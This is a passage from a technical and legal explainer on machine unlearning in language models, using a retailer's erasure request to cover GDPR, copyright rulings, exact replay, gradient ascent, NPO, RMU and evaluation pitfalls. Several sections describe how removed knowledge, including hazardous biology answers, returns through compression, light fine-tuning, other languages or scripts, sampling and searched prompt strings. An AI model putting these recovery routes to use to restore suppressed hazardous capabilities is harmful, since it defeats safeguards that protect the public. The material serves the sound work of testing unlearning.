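The researcher chooses the distance measure Dist and the tolerance τ (tau). Dist can compare the models' weights or their behaviour on a set of prompts. One common choice applies the inequality from differential privacy in both directions to the unlearned and retrained models.

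Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer fine-tunes 100 times without Mrs Okafor's complaint, and that 80 of the resulting models file a test complaint under Billing and 20 under Service. An exact procedure must produce the same 80:20 split in the long run. If Dist is the difference in the share of models that answer Billing, and τ is five percentage points, an approximate procedure passes on this test complaint when 75% to 85% of its models answer Billing. A procedure whose models never answered Billing would fail, although it might look like the most thorough at forgetting.

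Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting one finished model, because both definitions describe a procedure and the same weights could have come from training with or without the record. The best evidence is documentation of how the firm made the model.

Retraining from scratch on R is exact by definition, but it is usually far too expensive for a large model. The retailer can more easily redo its own fine-tuning, starting from the bought-in model and using only the other 9,999 complaints. This removes the influence of the copy of Mrs Okafor's complaint in the retailer's store. If she also posted the complaint on a review site that the developer trained on, the influence of that second copy remains.

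### What should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that the term "machine unlearning" should cover only exact and approximate unlearning as defined above. One of their reasons is that a forget set specifies what to remove, whereas most other requests leave someone to decide what they cover. A developer who has to make a model forget Stephen King must decide whether to remove only his biography or also the plots of his novels and the film adaptations. A model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France could still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. These are policy decisions, and there is no retrained model to compare the result with.

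Yoon and colleagues also think that the loose usage has distorted testing. Many tests count a model as having forgotten something when it stops giving the right answer. A model that refuses every question scores very well on such a test, even where a model retrained without the forget set would answer correctly from other sources. TOFU, a widely used set of tests, includes a comparison with a retrained model, but Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that used TOFU and left the comparison out.

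Their most persuasive example concerns abilities that outlast the text they came from. A company trains its model on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions to mathematics problems, generated by a rival's model. The rival's terms forbid this, and it demands that the company unlearn the traces. The scores below are invented to show how the request would work out:

| Model | Questions from the traces | New mathematics problems |
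| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the traces | 90% | 60% |
| Retrained without the traces | 35% | 40% |
| Trained with the traces, then taught to refuse those questions | 0% | 60% |
| Trained with the traces, then damaged in all mathematics | 5% | 10% |

A test that used only the questions from the traces would rank the refusing model first. But that model has kept the whole 20-point gain on new problems, which is what the rival objects to. The damaged model has lost too much, because the company's own data would have got it to 40% on new problems. Only a model that scores close to 35% on the questions from the traces and 40% on new problems may have unlearned the traces. If the retrained model had reached 60% on new problems without the traces, the unlearned model should reach 60% too.

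If the company can't afford the retrained model, Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute, such as the last version saved before training on the traces, as long as the company says what it is. That works well if the traces came near the end of training. If they came early, the saved version would also lack everything the model learned afterwards, and the comparison would exaggerate what the traces contributed.

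There is also a reasonable case for the wider usage, and Yoon and colleagues make much of it themselves. People who want a model to forget something often care only about exposure. Methods that stop output can work on very large models and without access to the training data. Retraining may not even give the requester what they want, because the retrained model can reproduce the deleted text from another copy left in the training data, or output something false in its place.

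Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, keep the single word "unlearning" and sort methods by whether the developer intends removal or suppression. Sorting by intention is a problem because, as they acknowledge, many methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it in practice. Yoon and colleagues would tolerate qualified terms, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each had its own standard of evidence.

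That compromise seems reasonable for researchers, but the strict usage is better in a letter to a customer. If the retailer tells Mrs Okafor that its model has "unlearned" her complaint, she will assume the complaint is gone, so if it has only added a filter, it should write "blocked" instead.

### Data protection law

The first kind of request often rests on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 17, a person can require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase data about them. At least one of these grounds has to apply:

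- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The controller relied on the person's consent, the person has withdrawn it, and no other legal basis remains.
- The person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

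A controller can keep data despite an erasure request as far as it needs them for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair.

If Mrs Okafor is disputing the charge to her late husband's account, the retailer can probably keep her complaint as evidence. But the exception covers only what the retailer needs, which is a copy in a claims file, not in a prompt or a training set. Under Article 12, the retailer normally has one month to tell her what it has done or give reasons for refusing. Article 19 also requires it to tell anyone it sent the complaint to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That includes the model's developer if the complaint ever went into a prompt.

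Article 17 doesn't mention models, though machine learning researchers often assume that it covers them. Bogen and colleagues describe the question as still very much open to debate. They think the article probably doesn't go so far as to require deleting a whole model because one person asked, since the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data.

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model's weights don't contain personal data. In its view, merely storing a model is therefore not processing personal data, and nobody can demand erasure from the weights. People can still exercise their rights over the inputs and outputs of a service built on the model.

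The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different position that December. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even though no record is visible there. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that somebody could extract a person's data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

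Authorities have to consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A public model therefore needs more testing than one that only a firm's employees can access. Some models can't pass this testing, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

The test is strict because it has to hold for every person in the training data. A clean result on 1,000 reviews is still compatible with an extraction rate of about 0.3%, or 30 customers across 10,000 complaints. The EDPB doesn't give a number for "insignificant". It also notes that data inferred from a model can be personal even when they are wrong.

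The two positions lead to the same action in most cases, since both let Mrs Okafor demand changes to prompts, logs and outputs. They differ over a model fine-tuned on her complaint. Under Hamburg's view, the retailer could delete the row in its store and keep the model, whereas under the EDPB's it would first have to show that her data can't be recovered from the model. The EDPB's position fits the technical evidence better, because a model that can recite most of a novel plainly stores some of it. That evidence is weaker for a complaint that appeared once, which is a good reason to decide case by case. The Court of Justice of the European Union hasn't settled the matter. Its first case about generative AI concerns copyright, according to its *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026).

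The retailer also has to consider how the developer trained the model. If a bought-in model contains personal data, the EDPB expects authorities to ask whether the buyer checked that the developer trained it lawfully. The check might cover where the data came from and whether a court or an authority has ruled against the developer. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but the finished model is truly anonymous, this shouldn't affect its later use. The GDPR would still apply to the complaints that the retailer feeds into the model.

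In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data, so the firm should check the text in force when a request arrives.

### Copyright in memorised text

For a copyright holder, much depends on whether the weights legally contain a copy of the work. Courts have disagreed about this.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, and a Munich regional court ruled in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's output and found them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model's parameters embodied the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. An exception in EU copyright law lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns. The European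 Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court considered this exception so clearly inapplicable that it didn't refer the question to the EU's top court.

The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court.

In July 2026 the Munich regional court also ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, in a case about six compositions. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The court again treated memorisation in the model as a reproduction. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail in compression but is still a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this contradicts the UK ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI.

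It isn't clear what a developer has to do about a copy in its model's weights. Conventus Law reports that in the OpenAI case the court accepted that removing training data from a model is difficult, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. To comply, a provider might filter outputs now and obtain licences or retrain for later versions. But if the weights are an infringing copy, a filter only prevents further copies in the output.

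In the United States, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* were the first rulings on whether training a language model on books is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Both judges found in June 2025 that it can be. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce their books to any substantial extent. Each judge therefore left the main question about memorised text undecided:

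- In *Bartz*, the judge took it for granted that the models kept compressed copies of the books. The authors didn't allege that any infringing copy had reached a user, so the judge didn't have to decide what would follow if one had.
- In *Kadrey*, testing had drawn no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. The judge didn't have to decide how to treat a model that could recite whole chapters.

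Researchers have since extracted almost entire novels from commercial models, so a later court may well have to decide whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that it is, whether or not anybody ever extracts the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find that the US statute and earlier cases offer little guidance. They predict that courts will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, although they consider that result unsatisfying as policy.

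If their prediction is right, a memorised novel could count as a copy in a model that reproduces it on request but not in one that does so only after thousands of attempts, even if both have memorised it equally well. Safeguards against reproducing memorised text would then matter more in an American court than they seem to in Munich. More than a hundred US lawsuits over generative AI are pending. In the New York cases against OpenAI, Sag was still arguing in late October for fair use and for judging models by their output under realistic conditions (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026).

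The Munich court had expected the EU's top court to clarify the European position in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, but that now looks less likely. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the EU court on 3 November not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. The judges don't have to follow his advice.

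Szpunar concluded that a chatbot may, in certain circumstances, infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves news articles and reuses them in its answers. A publisher that finds its text in an answer may therefore have a complaint about retrieval rather than memory. In that case, the operator can fix the problem by no longer retrieving the articles, without changing the model's weights.

### People who can't ask, and people who lose out

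A right that works on request protects only the people who know to make one. The EDPB says that when authorities judge a developer's reasons for using personal data, they may consider whether people know their data are online. Complaints often mention people who don't know that there is anything to delete. The customer whose heater gave her son an electric shock wrote about the son, and another customer wrote about an adviser who hung up, whom a colleague could probably identify from the date. Mrs Okafor's husband is dead and can't make a request. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, although individual countries may add rules that do.

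The firm can help these people without waiting to hear from them. It can delete old complaints on a schedule and remove mentions of third parties before using a complaint for anything else. When one person asks for erasure, staff can check whether the same record describes somebody else. Building a large index of everyone the complaints mention, just so that those people could exercise their rights, would be a mistake because it would create a new store of personal data.

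Removal can also make a model work less well for other people, who may be similar to the person who asked. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing a chosen set of facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones. If the few customers who mentioned hearing aids all withdrew their complaints, a model fine-tuned on the rest might be worse at sorting complaints from deaf customers. Under the strict definition that is the correct result, because a retrained model would have the same weakness. The firm can fix the weakness with invented complaints, or by asking other deaf customers for permission to use theirs.

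It seems wrong to refuse Mrs Okafor because her complaint is useful. She told the firm about her husband's death to stop a charge, and she didn't agree to improve its software. A request from the heater's manufacturer to remove information about the electric shocks from the assistant is different, because a company has no right of erasure under the GDPR and other customers have a strong interest in knowing about the danger. Requests from politicians and executives can be harder, since the same record may mix a home address with a matter of public concern. The firm should then remove the address and leave the rest, which is easy in a document but much harder in a model's weights.

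Thorough removal can also hurt the person who requested it, because a model with no information about someone may invent some when a user asks, and a false story could do more harm than the true one. If the person has a public profile, the firm should ask whether they want the model to have no data about them or to decline to answer questions about them, because the two require different work.

### Matching the request to the evidence

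The law gives little guidance on what proof a requester should get. The GDPR requires the retailer to tell Mrs Okafor what action it has taken, and to be able to show an authority that it complied. She has no practical way to check for herself. In a fair reply, the retailer would list the places that staff searched, the model version and the date, and would state what remains. It shouldn't show her other customers' records as proof that hers is missing.

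Some rows of this table list more evidence than the law requires. The retailer can supply this evidence for its own systems, but it has to ask the developer for evidence about the bought-in model's weights.

| Request | Goal | Where the work is | Evidence owed to the requester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Delete my complaint", which nobody used for training | Erase the record | Complaint store, search index, prompt, cache, saved conversations, both companies' logs | A list of the places searched, with deletion dates and the developer's confirmation |
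| "Delete my complaint", which the firm used for fine-tuning | Erase the record and its influence | All of the above, plus the fine-tuned weights | A training record showing that the new model never used the complaint, or a comparison with such a model |
| "Your supplier trained on my review" | Erase the record's influence | The developer's training data and weights | The developer's answer, and any tests of the output, described as tests of output only |
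| "Your assistant gives out my address" | Stop the output, and erase any stored source | Retrieval store, prompt and saved conversations first, then an output filter or the weights | The source, if staff found it, and results from reworded questions, with a statement of whether the weights changed |
| "Your assistant recites my lyrics" | Stop the output, and possibly remove the copy from the model | Output filter, and the weights if a court treats them as a copy | Results from attempts to extract the lyrics, with the number of attempts and the model version |
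| "Your assistant reuses my news articles" | Stop the retrieval | Retrieval store and cache | Retrieval logs showing no use of the articles after a given date |
| "You trained on our reasoning traces" | Erase their influence, including any skill that came only from them | Weights and training data | Scores on new problems, beside those of a model trained without the traces |
| "The model must not help to build weapons" | Remove the capability | Weights, with filters on prompts and answers | Failure on new tasks, including when testers supply the missing knowledge in the prompt |

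## Changing the weights and testing whether the data are gone

If the retailer has fine-tuned a model on its complaints, the most reliable way to remove Mrs Okafor's complaint from the weights is to repeat the fine-tuning without it. This is practical because fine-tuning on 10,000 short texts is a small job, and one new run can handle several requests. The retrained model is also the reference for judging every other removal method, since without it nobody can tell whether an output comes from memorised text or is just a good guess.

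A developer that wants to remove one review from its pre-training data has to repeat all of pre-training and every later stage, which is rarely affordable. Yoon and colleagues point out that the developer may also no longer have the original training set-up or good records of where its data came from.

### Replaying the training run

A record can't have affected the weights before the training step that first used it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, uses this fact to delete records exactly without always starting from the beginning. During the original run, the developer has to keep:

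- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals, along with the running averages that the training program uses to set its next adjustment
- a log of every small batch, with the records it contained, their order, the random seed, the learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustments) and the training step it belonged to
- the exact software and hardware settings

When a request arrives, the program works as follows:

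1. Find the first step that used the record, and load the last checkpoint from before that step.
2. Make a copy of the training data without the record.
3. Repeat every later step from the log, putting a blank with zero weight wherever the record used to be.

The replay needs only the record's ID, so the developer can delete the text straight away. But if the ID contains a customer's name, the log holds personal data.

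The largest test used Pythia 2.8B on a single GPU. After 1,013 of 20,256 records were deleted, all 2,775,208,960 weights matched those from a separate reference run, bit for bit. A test on Llama 3.2 1B, with 400 of 4,000 examples deleted, also produced an exact match. Both tests replayed a short extra training run on an existing model, and Abdullah X hasn't shown that the method works across the many GPUs developers use to train large models. The Pythia run covered about 5 million tokens and took 53 minutes. Pythia's pre-training covered about 300 billion tokens, which would take that GPU nearly six years at the same speed.

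The log for the Pythia run took up 4.1 megabytes and one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes, so checkpoints account for nearly all the storage. A developer can't create the log after the run, which rules the method out for most existing models.

Replay saves time only if the deleted records came late in training. In the Pythia 2.8B test it took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, because one of the deleted records appeared almost at the start. If m deleted records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the program can expect to repeat about

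m / (m + 1)

of the run. That is 50% for one record and 95% for 20. Several passes over the same data make it worse. With three passes, a complaint first appears on average halfway through the first one, so the program has to repeat 83% of the run. The retailer might as well start again. A developer with a long run could benefit more if it put the data it was most likely to have to delete near the end. When the deleted records came late in a test on a smaller Pythia model, the program repeated 41% of the steps.

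Exact deletion may hardly change a model's answers. In the Llama test, the model's scores on questions about the deleted examples were almost the same before and after deletion. The training run used a very low learning rate, so the model may have learned little from those examples, but Abdullah X didn't measure what it knew before training. Someone who checked only the answers might have concluded that an exact deletion had failed.

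The experiments also show that "the model trained without the record" can refer to more than one model. Dropping the deleted records and packing the rest into full batches produced different weights from replaying the training with blanks in place of those records, even though both runs used the same remaining data. Either model is a legitimate reference, but a developer that claims exact deletion has to state which one it matched.

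### Approximate methods

Developers that can't retrain or replay usually train the finished model a little further, with an objective in two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the total of the forget loss and the retain loss, with α setting the balance between them. The forget loss falls as the model unlearns the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on other text. These methods need the text of the forget set, so a firm that has already deleted every stored copy of Mrs Okafor's complaint can't use them to remove it from the model.

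The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the probability p of each text y after its prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it, using

forget loss = log p(y | x)

Suppose the model has memorised "You still charge my late husband's account". Gradient ascent makes "husband's" less and less probable after "my late". The loss has no minimum, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped reciting the sentence. Other widows use the same words, so the model also gets worse at reading their complaints. If training continues, it can lose the ability to write coherent text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested gradient ascent on MUSE, a set of unlearning tests built from news articles and the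 *Harry Potter* novels. Without a retain loss, the model lost nearly all of its performance on the material it was meant to keep. With one, performance fell by 18%.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the memorised text as an example of a bad answer, and pushes less hard as the text becomes less probable. If r is the probability of the text now divided by its probability in the original model, then

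forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that controls how quickly the push fades. Compared with gradient ascent, the push is multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This equals 1 at the start. With β set to 1, it drops to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. The model may then finish "my late" with another likely word, such as "mother's", and produce a complaint that nobody made. NPO usually does less damage to other abilities than gradient ascent, but it may also remove less.

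Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal processing. Each layer turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations. RMU picks one layer and trains the model with

forget loss = ‖h(x) − c·u‖²
retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the layer's activation for text x, h₀(x) is the activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its strength. When the model reads text like the forget set, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the answer comes out wrong or garbled. The retain loss protects only the kinds of text in the retain data, so RMU can also scramble the activations for harmless text on a nearby subject. RMU is therefore better suited to removing a whole subject, such as dangerous biology, than to removing one complaint that closely resembles thousands of others.

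It is hard to say which method is best. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a matched comparison on TOFU in which RMU suppressed memorised answers more than a simplified version of NPO but did more damage elsewhere. Gradient ascent with a retain loss also suppressed the answers strongly, but it moved the model so far from the retrained reference that it scored badly on privacy. Without the privacy score, it ranked above the others. Too much suppression harms privacy because it leaves a trace. If a model assigns Mrs Okafor's complaint a much lower probability than similar complaints it was not trained on, an observer can infer that somebody removed hers.

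Damage also builds up over repeated requests. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B one request at a time, and the model's accuracy collapsed within 25 requests on the material it should have kept. A firm with one request a week would reach that point in six months. Their own method skips text that repeats earlier requests, uses gentler training for requests that affect the model strongly, and changes only the most relevant layers. It preserved the model's general abilities through as many as 300 requests. The retailer can avoid the build-up by redoing its fine-tuning for each request.

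### What is hard to remove

Facts that a model saw often in training are hard to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them some of the biographies ten times as often as others. They then tried to remove one fact about each person, such as their employer, using gradient ascent on questions about it.

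In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare biographies. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography to continue, it supplied the removed fact about 20 percentage points more often for the common biographies than for the rare ones. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies widened in larger models, so a larger model could appear to have forgotten a fact while keeping more of it. Training the model to answer "I don't know" removed even less, and its accuracy at completing the biographies never fell below 98%.

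The removal also damaged the smallest model's answers about people who weren't targets. Its accuracy on questions about them fell by 25%, but its accuracy on their biographies fell by only about 10%. Krishnan and colleagues saw similar patterns in the open model OLMo 7B, using real facts such as capital cities and who wrote particular books. The common facts in that experiment appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. Answers to ordinary questions got worse during unlearning, while scores on two multiple-choice tests barely moved, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

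These results are fairly encouraging for removing a complaint that appeared once, but discouraging for removing song lyrics copied across thousands of websites. Frequency probably isn't the only factor. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* suggests that how the training data expresses a fact may also matter. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the unlearning methods themselves, saying they mostly disrupt general representations that harmless abilities also use. Later fine-tuning easily restores these representations, and the removed knowledge comes back with them.

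### A testing procedure

An owner of the weights can test an approximate method in six steps:

1. Confirm that the original model knows the material. Otherwise a wrong answer afterwards proves nothing.
2. Train a reference model without the forget set, or choose the closest available substitute.
3. Ask all three models about the material in its original words, in paraphrases, in other languages and through related questions. Sample several answers to each.
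4. Compress copies of the unlearned and reference models, and ask again.
5. Fine-tune fresh copies of both models on the same small set of harmless text, and ask again.
6. Check other abilities with open questions as well as multiple choice.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, offer a useful score for the third step. It uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct answers:

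share left = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

If the original model gives the answers a probability of 0.90, a reference model that never saw them gives 0.10, and the unlearned model gives 0.30, then 25% of the access gained from the forget set remains. A negative score means that the unlearned model gives the answers a lower probability than the reference model does.

Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language, removed them in that language, and then tested up to 173 other combinations of language and script. They stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of the access in the original language. These are the averages over three families of models:

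| Method | Left in the original language | Left when only the question changes language | Left when question and answer both change | Left in the worst language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified NPO | 2.8% | 9.0% | 18.2% | 49.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.3% | 3.6% | −10.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | −0.2% | 8.9% | 36.5% | 75.4% |

RMU appeared to remove all access to the facts in the original language but left three-quarters of it in the worst one. The average for gradient ascent is negative even though a quarter of the access remained in one language, so a tester should report the worst result as well as the average. Removing the facts in every language at once did more damage to the models' other knowledge. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that removal mostly stays within one language, though some carries over between similar languages such as English and French.

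A model can still give a removed answer when the question is written in a different script. One removal, which used Hindi questions in Roman letters, cut the probability of an author's genre from 0.538 to below 0.001 for a question in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for one in the usual Hindi script. Wording has a smaller effect. After another removal, an author's name had a probability of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began "What is".

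Testers should ask related questions because a model can sometimes infer a removed fact from others it retains, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) explains. The retailer's model might no longer connect Mrs Okafor with a complaint about her husband's account, but if it still associates her name with bereavement and a billing dispute, a user could guess the rest. Testers should also sample several answers to each question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work in which sampling recovered most of the knowledge that seemed missing from the models' single most probable answers.

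### Compression

Many operators compress a model before they deploy it, by rounding its weights to a small set of values (quantisation). With N bits per weight, a simple version is

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight / Δ), where Δ = largest weight / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.312 to 0.308. With 4 bits, the step size Δ is 0.1 and both values round to 0.3, so compression undoes the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values round to different numbers.

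Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes like this to avoid damaging other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tested methods with a retain loss or a similar constraint on MUSE. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before compression to 4 bits, and 83% after it. The most striking case was the *Harry Potter* novels, where the share rose from 13% to about 89%. *QUAIL* (2026) found that over 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

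In a retest on Llama 2 7B, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 8-bit models generally behaved much like uncompressed ones, while 4-bit models did worst. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent survived 4-bit compression, but only because it had changed the model so much that the model was no longer very useful.

Newer methods lose less of their effect when the model is compressed. For the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the score for word-for-word recall of news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of their contents from 19.4 to 28.8, but slightly lowered both scores on books. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. The original failure therefore isn't inevitable, but a developer has to test the compressed model that users will get.

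Compression can also change a model's answers without recovering the removed data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that also read images, counts a better score on the forget set as recovery only if the score on matched control questions doesn't rise by a similar amount. It tests each compression method separately because the methods round differently.

### Further fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune the models they receive, which can restore removed knowledge even when the new data don't contain it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a test on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The unlearning method RMU had reduced a model's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9% (guessing would give 25%). Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain data raised accuracy to 62.4%.

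Five examples of other material can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With larger fine-tuning sets, the model might learn something new, but comparing it with the reference model resolves this uncertainty. If the unlearned model regains the answers much faster than the reference model does with the same training, it probably still had some of them. If both improve at the same rate, the unlearned model learned them from the training.

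Some newer methods pass this test. *RepSelect* (2026) fine-tuned an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B on 282 documents of general biology or unrelated text, and also compressed it. Neither change raised the probability of the removed answers by more than 0.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning on text closer to the removed material was a stronger attack, so a developer that expects hostile users should test against that too.

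### What the standard benchmarks measure

Most published results come from a few shared benchmarks, and a good score on one may be a poor guide to how well a method will handle a particular removal request.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | How it scores the result | Retrained reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors, added by fine-tuning | Compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers with the reference model's | Yes |
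| MUSE | News articles or the *Harry Potter* novels | Word-for-word recall, knowledge of the contents, membership inference and effects on other abilities | Yes, but recall and knowledge scores simply count lower as better |
| RWKU | Knowledge about real people and other entities | Fill-in-the-blank and ordinary questions, membership inference and hostile prompts | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

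TOFU is the closest match to Mrs Okafor's request, but it tests the removal of facts recently added to the model, and a method that removes those may do worse on something that appeared many times in pre-training. MUSE suits a complaint that a model recites lyrics. RWKU and WMDP can show that a model has stopped giving out certain knowledge, but not that it resembles a model that was never trained on the data.

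### Why the tests are inconclusive

Feng and colleagues argued in June 2025 that the usual tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is. One reason is that testing can add information to the model. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had never read about its invented authors, and fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors also rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for a recovered memory.

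A long prompt can have the same effect. Some tests use a program to search for a 100-token string that makes the model correctly answer questions about the removed material. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, while the answers to 55% of the WMDP-Bio questions take up about 1,430, so in principle the string could supply those answers itself. To check, they trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy to search for a string. Adding the string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

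This shows that a prompt can distort a test, but the 1,500 bits are an upper limit, and the search used only seven questions. Part of the gain may have come from drawing out information already stored in the original model. The experiment is still a good reason to run every such prompt on the reference model too.

The result also depends on how the model has to answer. A string found by search raised an unlearned model's accuracy to 53.9% when it had to choose the letter of the right answer, but accuracy with the same kind of string was only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Another test looked for short prompts that produce the right answer. Both RMU and NPO seemed to work when the model picked a letter. When it had to write the answer, RMU still seemed to work, but the NPO model did better than the original. A developer that ran only one of these tests could have concluded either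 that unlearning had worked or that it had failed, depending on the test.

Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test may add and reporting results for several formats. They used small models and few unlearning methods, so they haven't shown that every published result is wrong. But showing that data are gone, or still there, takes more than one kind of test and a comparison with a model that never had the data.

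### What 300 clean probes prove

Suppose the retailer asks its unlearned model 300 questions about removed complaints, and none of the answers leaks anything. If the true leak rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^300

If the leak rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 probes would be 4.9%. A firm that sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of probes gives the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 probes with no leaks.

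The calculation assumes that staff drew the questions at random from some larger set, and the limit applies only to that set. Testing 300 English questions doesn't set a limit for Hindi ones, and 300 light rewordings of one question are closer to a single probe than to 300 separate ones. The limit also doesn't apply to someone who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works. If the firm runs five kinds of probe, with 300 of each, and wants to be 95% confident in all five limits together, each limit rises to about 1.5%.

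A leak rate below 1% may still be too high, because an assistant that answered 1,000 such questions a day could leak nearly ten times a day.

### Who can change the weights

Every method here requires access to the weights. Replay also needs the training log and checkpoints, and the approximate methods need the forget set and usually some retain data. The owner of the model can have all of these. A firm that rents a model through an online service has none of them, so it can only ask the developer to remove the data. It can test the model's answers afterwards, but it can't compress or fine-tune a copy to see whether the removed data come back.

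Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the service. The retailer could then delete its fine-tuned version and order a new one trained without Mrs Okafor's complaint. This would not change the developer's original model.

A developer that has published its model's weights can release a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but it can't change or inspect the copies that other people keep. Someone with both versions may even be able to work out what the developer removed, as in a case cited in the survey by Xu, Du and colleagues.

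## Blocking content without changing the weights

A firm that rents a model still controls what it sends to the model and what it does with the output. It can use this control to keep certain content from users, or to make the model respond as if it had never learned something. The retailer will need this when a publisher wants lyrics to stop appearing and the developer takes months to act or refuses. A firm that owns its weights may also want it, because staff can change a prompt in minutes, while a new training run may take weeks.

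### Unlearning through the prompt

In-context unlearning deals with records that a firm has used for fine-tuning. Training on a labelled complaint usually makes a model more confident of that label. Pawelczyk and colleagues bring the confidence back down by showing the model the same record with a wrong label. They build the prompt in three steps:

1. Start with each record in the forget set, and give it a label picked at random from the wrong ones.
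2. Add two to six other records from the same kind of data, with their correct labels.
3. Add the new query, and take the model's most probable answer.

Suppose the retailer fine-tuned its rented model through the developer's service, and the training data included Mrs Okafor's complaint under Billing. To sort a new complaint about a doorbell, it would send:

```
Complaint: You still charge my late husband's account. Mrs D. Okafor.
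Category: Service

Complaint: The kettle died after two days.
Category: Fault

Complaint: The courier left my parcel in the rain outside 12 Mill Lane.
Category: Delivery

Complaint: You took my money for a lamp that never arrived. Order 40417.
Category: Billing

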